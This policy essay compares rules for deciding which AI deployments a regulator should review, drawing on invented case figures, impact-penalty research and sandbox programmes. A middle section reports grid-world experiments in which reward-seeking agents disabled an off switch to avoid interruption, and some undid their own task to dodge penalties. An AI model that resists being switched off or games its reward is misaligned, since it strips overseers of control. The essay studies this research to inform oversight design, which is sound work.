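A regulator could use any of four measures to decide which deployments to examine: expected harm, the size of the net effect, the gross effect (gains and losses added together rather than offset), or spread combined with the time needed to undo the deployment. The invented cases from the first section show where these rules give different results, and adding a fifth case makes the differences clearer.

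Case E is a national ambulance dispatch system. It saves 10,000 people a year by getting crews to them sooner, but 9,900 others die because crews reach them later. The net effect is +100 lives, as in A and B. Long use in other countries has established that figure about as precisely as trials have for A.

The first four cases need some extra figures, also invented:

| Case | Lives saved per year | Foreseen deaths per year | Standard deviation of net effect | Time to undo |
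|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: well-tested triage tool | 105 | 5 | 50 | 1 month |
| B: new diagnostic tool | 101 | 1 | 100 | 2 years |
| C: cost-cutting care tool | 10 | 110 | 100 | 6 months |
| D: scheduling tool | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 week |
| E: ambulance dispatch | 10,000 | 9,900 | 50 | 1 month |

B would take longest to undo because hospitals that rely on it would stop replacing radiologists who leave.

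Suppose the regulator examines anything that scores at least 50 lives a year on the first three measures. For the fourth, it multiplies the standard deviation by the years needed to undo the deployment and examines anything that scores at least 25.

| Case | Expected harm | Absolute net effect | Gross effects | Spread × years to undo | Worth a close look? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 100, selected | 110, selected | 4 | No |
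| B | 1 | 100, selected | 102, selected | 200, selected | Yes |
| C | 110, selected | 100, selected | 120, selected | 50, selected | Yes |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | No |
| E | 9,900, selected | 100, selected | 19,900, selected | 4 | Yes |

For A to D, the last column follows from the value-of-information results, which show that even a perfect check on A or D has very little value. E deserves a close look although its net effect is not in doubt, because somebody should decide whether 9,900 people may die so that 10,000 others live, and whether a better design could save the 10,000 without hurting the 9,900.

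A trigger based on expected harm selects C and E but misses B. The regulator could lower the threshold to one death a year to catch B, but would then have to examine A as well. A has more foreseen deaths than B partly because researchers have studied it for longer, so this rule can penalise a developer for testing.

If net effect is the trigger, the regulator examines A, B, C and E, with no way to tell which matters most. The list includes E only by luck, because if the dispatch system killed 90 more people a year, its net benefit would drop to 10 lives and the regulator would ignore it. A system should not be able to avoid examination by killing more people, which is a good reason to copy the ban on netting in the 2024 American environmental rule.

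Triggering oversight by gross effects rightly puts E far ahead of every other case, but needlessly includes A. Gross effects are also hard to measure. Official statistics would show only that deaths had fallen by 100, and even a randomised trial can't identify the people who would have survived under the old system. Analysts would have to compare groups, such as people living near an ambulance station and people living far from one, and could miss losses within a group.

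A trigger that combines spread with time to undo picks out B and C but misses E, whose effect is well known and whose software the ambulance service could replace within a month. Replacing the software would not undo the deaths that had already occurred, so the regulator could count irreversible effects instead of irreversible deployments. But nearly every medical system affects who dies, so this would exclude very little.

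For these five cases, the best rule is to examine a deployment if it scores highly on either expected harm or the combination of spread and time to undo. This rule selects B, C and E and leaves out A and D. Its success is a problem for the simplest version of the sign-neutral view, because neither measure includes benefits. But a regulator needs expert help to estimate B's spread, while the developer's brochure probably includes the forecast of 101 lives saved. Gross effects are therefore a better first screen, and the regulator can look at the evidence and the time to undo before deciding what to require. If the screen is short, including A by mistake wastes little effort.

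Ruling out netting also matters when the regulator decides whether to allow a system. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a way to train AI systems that make decisions. It scores each action by its expected outcome minus a separate penalty for the rate at which the action harms people. With an extra weight of 2% on each person harmed, E's score would be 100 − 0.02 × 9,900 = −98, while A's would still be 99.9. Choosing the weight is a moral decision as much as a technical one.

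### Penalising AI agents for gains as well as losses

Nobody appears to have compared these triggers experimentally on real deployments. The closest comparison comes from work, mostly between 2018 and 2020, on AI agents, which are programs that choose actions to earn a reward. Researchers wanted to stop agents from doing damage while pursuing a goal. They couldn't list everything that a cleaning robot mustn't break, so they added a general penalty for changing the world. They had to decide whether to penalise only losses or all changes, much as a regulator has to choose between a harm-only trigger and a sign-neutral one.

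Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested both versions in tiny simulated grid worlds. They based the penalty on how much harder an action made it to reach other possible states of the world, compared with doing nothing. If the agent breaks a vase, for example, it can no longer reach any state with an intact vase. They multiplied the penalty by a number that set how cautious the agent would be, then subtracted the result from the task reward.

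In one test, an off switch would end the session before the agent reached its goal, unless the agent disabled the switch. Suppose disabling the switch raises the number of further states the agent can reach from zero to ten. A penalty on losses is then zero, because nothing has become harder to reach, while a penalty on all changes is ten. As this predicts, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, and agents penalized for all changes left it alone.

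However, when Krakovna and colleagues measured change from the starting state instead, both kinds of agent left the switch alone. The difference also didn't hold in a similar test where an interruption trapped the agent rather than ending the session.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, found much the same with a different measure, attainable utility preservation. It penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve a set of other goals, which can be random. The full method passed all five of their tests, which included not pushing a crate into a corner and not bumping into a person. A version that penalised only decreases passed four and failed the off-switch test. So did a simpler version that penalised all changes but looked only one step ahead, because most of the gain from disabling the switch came later.

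Penalising gains can also stop an agent from doing good. Krakovna and colleagues warned of this, and Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, saw an extreme form of it when they applied the method to a much larger game. When they raised the penalty far enough, the agent stopped moving. At a moderate setting, the method worked well in the most chaotic of four tasks, where the agent earned 11% more reward than an ordinary agent and caused 39% as much damage. In another task, it earned less reward than the ordinary agent and still caused 63% as much damage.

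Later work tried other designs. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), for example, rewards an agent for keeping future tasks possible. Interest then faded as the field turned to language models, but *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty on all changes for use with language-model agents.

These experiments have limited relevance to policy. They show that an increase can be dangerous and that a rule counting only losses can miss it. But the increase was in the agent's own options and benefited nobody else. This is a reason to examine an AI system that gains control over its surroundings or that people would struggle to switch off, but it gives little support to examining B on the grounds that B may save a hundred lives.

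The early experiments also used simulated worlds, most of them tiny. In a 2019 online discussion, *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, several people doubted that impact measures would work outside simulations. Taking a different route to work may change which people are eventually born, so in a literal sense every action has a large impact. A measure that ignores human values would mostly record things like the positions of air molecules. A regulator who counts lives avoids this problem by deciding in advance what matters.

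A penalty also discourages large changes, whereas a trigger only leads someone to review them. The two become similar when the review is so burdensome that a developer abandons a good system, much as the agent stopped moving.

### How companies could avoid a size trigger

In another of Krakovna's tests, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. Because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, an intact vase counted as a change and was penalized. Some agents collected the reward, then put the vase back on the belt and let it break to avoid further penalties. The researchers fixed this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, so that the agent was penalized only once for each change.

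Companies would also look for loopholes, starting with the estimate of an impact's size. A developer knows its own system best but has the most to gain from a convenient answer. The regulator could let the developer make the forecast and have an independent evaluator check it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* treats third-party evaluation as a key source of transparency and suggests legal protection for evaluators. It focuses mainly on the risks of advanced models, but an evaluator could examine a claimed benefit in the same way. This would cost money and require access to confidential data. Evaluators who depend on developers for work may also be lenient, so the regulator should choose the evaluator and charge the developer.

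A company could tell the regulator that its tool will save 10 lives a year and tell investors that it will save 100. The regulator could use the highest figure the company has given anyone, including customers, but companies might then make only vague claims, and hospitals would learn less about what they were buying. Investors also mostly hear about money rather than lives. The regulator could instead ask how many patients the company expects to serve, which is hard to disguise because the company has to bill somebody for them.

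Random audits would help with forecasts below the threshold, but only if the fines were large. If understating a benefit saves a company £1 million in review costs and the regulator audits one forecast in ten, the fine must exceed £10 million before an honest forecast is cheaper. A fine that size would be harsh on a small company that had made an honest mistake, so the regulator would have to show that the company knew its forecast was too low.

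A developer could also stay below the threshold by splitting a deployment. The developer of B could sell ten slightly different versions to ten hospital groups, with each version expected to save about ten lives a year. The regulator could add up all deployments that have the same purpose and mostly the same software, much as the EU's highest court refused to let Madrid divide its ring road into small projects. A running total would also catch a tool that starts small and spreads for innocent reasons.

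This approach requires a register of small deployments and would cause a lot of argument about which systems count as the same. If every tool built on the same general-purpose model counted as one deployment, D might need a full review because it shared a model with B. Grouping tools by what they do would avoid that, but a developer could then describe one purpose in several ways.

### Too few reviewers

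Even if every company were honest, a regulator would soon run out of staff. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs a regulatory sandbox called the AI Airlock, where its staff and outside experts work with developers of medical AI. Companies can try new products there under supervision, and regulators can learn how existing rules apply. According to the Datasphere Initiative's *MHRA* (2026), the Airlock accepted 4 of 36 applicants in its pilot and 7 of 51 in its second phase.

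The government has since given the programme £1.2 million a year until 2029, as Digital Health's *MHRA secures £3.6m to expand AI regulatory sandbox* reports. If the programme continues to take about seven products a year, that is roughly £170,000 each. Working that closely with all 51 applicants would cost nearly £9 million a year.

Demand is growing in finance too. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial companies, runs a sandbox and related services for firms with new products. AI featured in 37% of recent applications, up from 31% in 2025, according to the FCA's *What we’re learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026). Because 92% of applicants had never used these services, reviewers can seldom rely on what they already know about a company.

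A short screen can avoid most of the review work. Suppose a country has 1,000 new AI deployments a year, a full review takes 60 working days, and a screen takes one. If each reviewer works 220 days a year, fully reviewing every deployment would require about 273 reviewers. Screening every deployment and fully reviewing the 50 most important would require about 18.

A one-day screen will miss some dangerous systems, because a reviewer has no time to test anything. The regulator could fully review a few deployments chosen at random each year to find out how many the screen misses. Adding ten of these reviews would take roughly three more reviewers. Charging companies for reviews would pay for more staff, but a flat fee would burden a start-up much more than a large company.

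### Matching the duty to the case

The screen could consist of three questions. How many people will the system help and how many will it hurt, counted separately? What evidence supports those figures, and does it measure the outcome that matters? How long would it take to go back to the old way of working?

Every deployment would at least go on the register, which the running total requires anyway. The company would file its forecast, say how it will measure the result and record how well the existing service performs. For D, that could be a one-page form with no further duties. For A, the company would only need to add a yearly report of results, since the trials have already answered the main questions.

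B needs a staged release with independent measurement. It could start in a random half of hospitals while researchers compare deaths in the two halves. If the forecast is right, a six-month stage would miss the chance to save about 25 lives, half as many as keeping B out of every hospital for that time. But it would give researchers a fair comparison, which they wouldn't get if B started everywhere at once. Six months may be too short to settle the question, so the regulator should decide in advance what result would justify expanding B, extending the trial or withdrawing the tool.

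C should need approval before anyone uses it, because each month of delay is expected to save lives. E should also need prior approval, even though its net effect is good, because people who call an ambulance can't opt out of the dispatch system. The duties can differ for good and bad effects even though the screen treats both alike.

The answers can change after the screen. One product in the Airlock, TORTUS, listens to medical appointments and writes them up. Its developer and the regulator examined when such a tool goes beyond transcription and starts to influence clinical decisions, for example by suggesting diagnostic codes. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) warns that products built on language models may begin to do things outside their intended purpose if they lack active safeguards. A register therefore needs updating when a tool gains a new function,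 which companies will sometimes be slow to notice.

### What sandboxes and staged releases have found

Recent programmes offer some evidence about these duties but little about triggers, because companies apply to join and regulators don't choose products by the size of their effects.

Under an agreement with the company Doctronic, Utah is running a staged release of an AI system that handles requests to renew prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* explains that the state hopes to reduce clinicians' workload and make it easier for patients to continue their treatment. Physicians review the system's output in real time for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

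These stages are long enough to reveal common faults. An error that affects one patient in 100 has a 92% chance of affecting at least one of the first 250. But as in drug trials, much rarer faults may not appear until many more people are involved, so the state also needs to monitor later results.

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Physicians thus disagreed with a renewal recommendation in about six or seven of every 100 requests. The sample was small, and the physicians worked with Doctronic, so the state has started an independent review. Agreement is also an indirect measure, since a physician and an AI can agree to renew a drug that no longer suits the patient.

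In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also complained that the state hadn't consulted it and asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. According to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*, the state replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation in the first phase and that the system may not start new prescriptions or handle controlled substances. That answers the concern about immediate mistakes fairly well, but the board's concern about outdated treatment applies mostly to later phases, when physicians will check less and patients will have gone longer without an assessment.

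The Airlock's findings also support monitoring after launch. The MHRA concluded that controlled tests don't adequately reproduce real-world performance and that developers should plan their monitoring from the start. It added that people may check an AI system less as they get used to it being right, which fits P3, the premise that visible benefit makes failures harder to see. These conclusions come from case studies and workshops on seven products, some of which the programme tested only in simulation. An outside evaluation found that participants were very satisfied, but that doesn't show that patients were safer.

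Eight firms, including Barclays, Lloyds and UBS, are testing AI with real customers under the FCA's supervision (Retail Banker International, 2026). The uses being tested include investment guidance and payments made by AI agents. The tests began in April and finish at the end of the year, and the FCA plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027 (FCA, 2026).

Sandboxes can also become a way to remove rules without learning anything. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* argues that a bill in the US Congress would create "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation" in the name of innovation. The European Commission proposed a non-binding recommendation on sandboxes in September 2026. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) is more sympathetic to that plan but also sees it as a quiet attempt to simplify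 regulation.

Relaxing a rule can be a reasonable way to get evidence, as long as the company has to provide it. For B, the regulator could let hospitals use the tool early, provided that independent researchers receive the data every month. If the data stopped arriving, the permission would end automatically, and the developer would have to justify restoring it.
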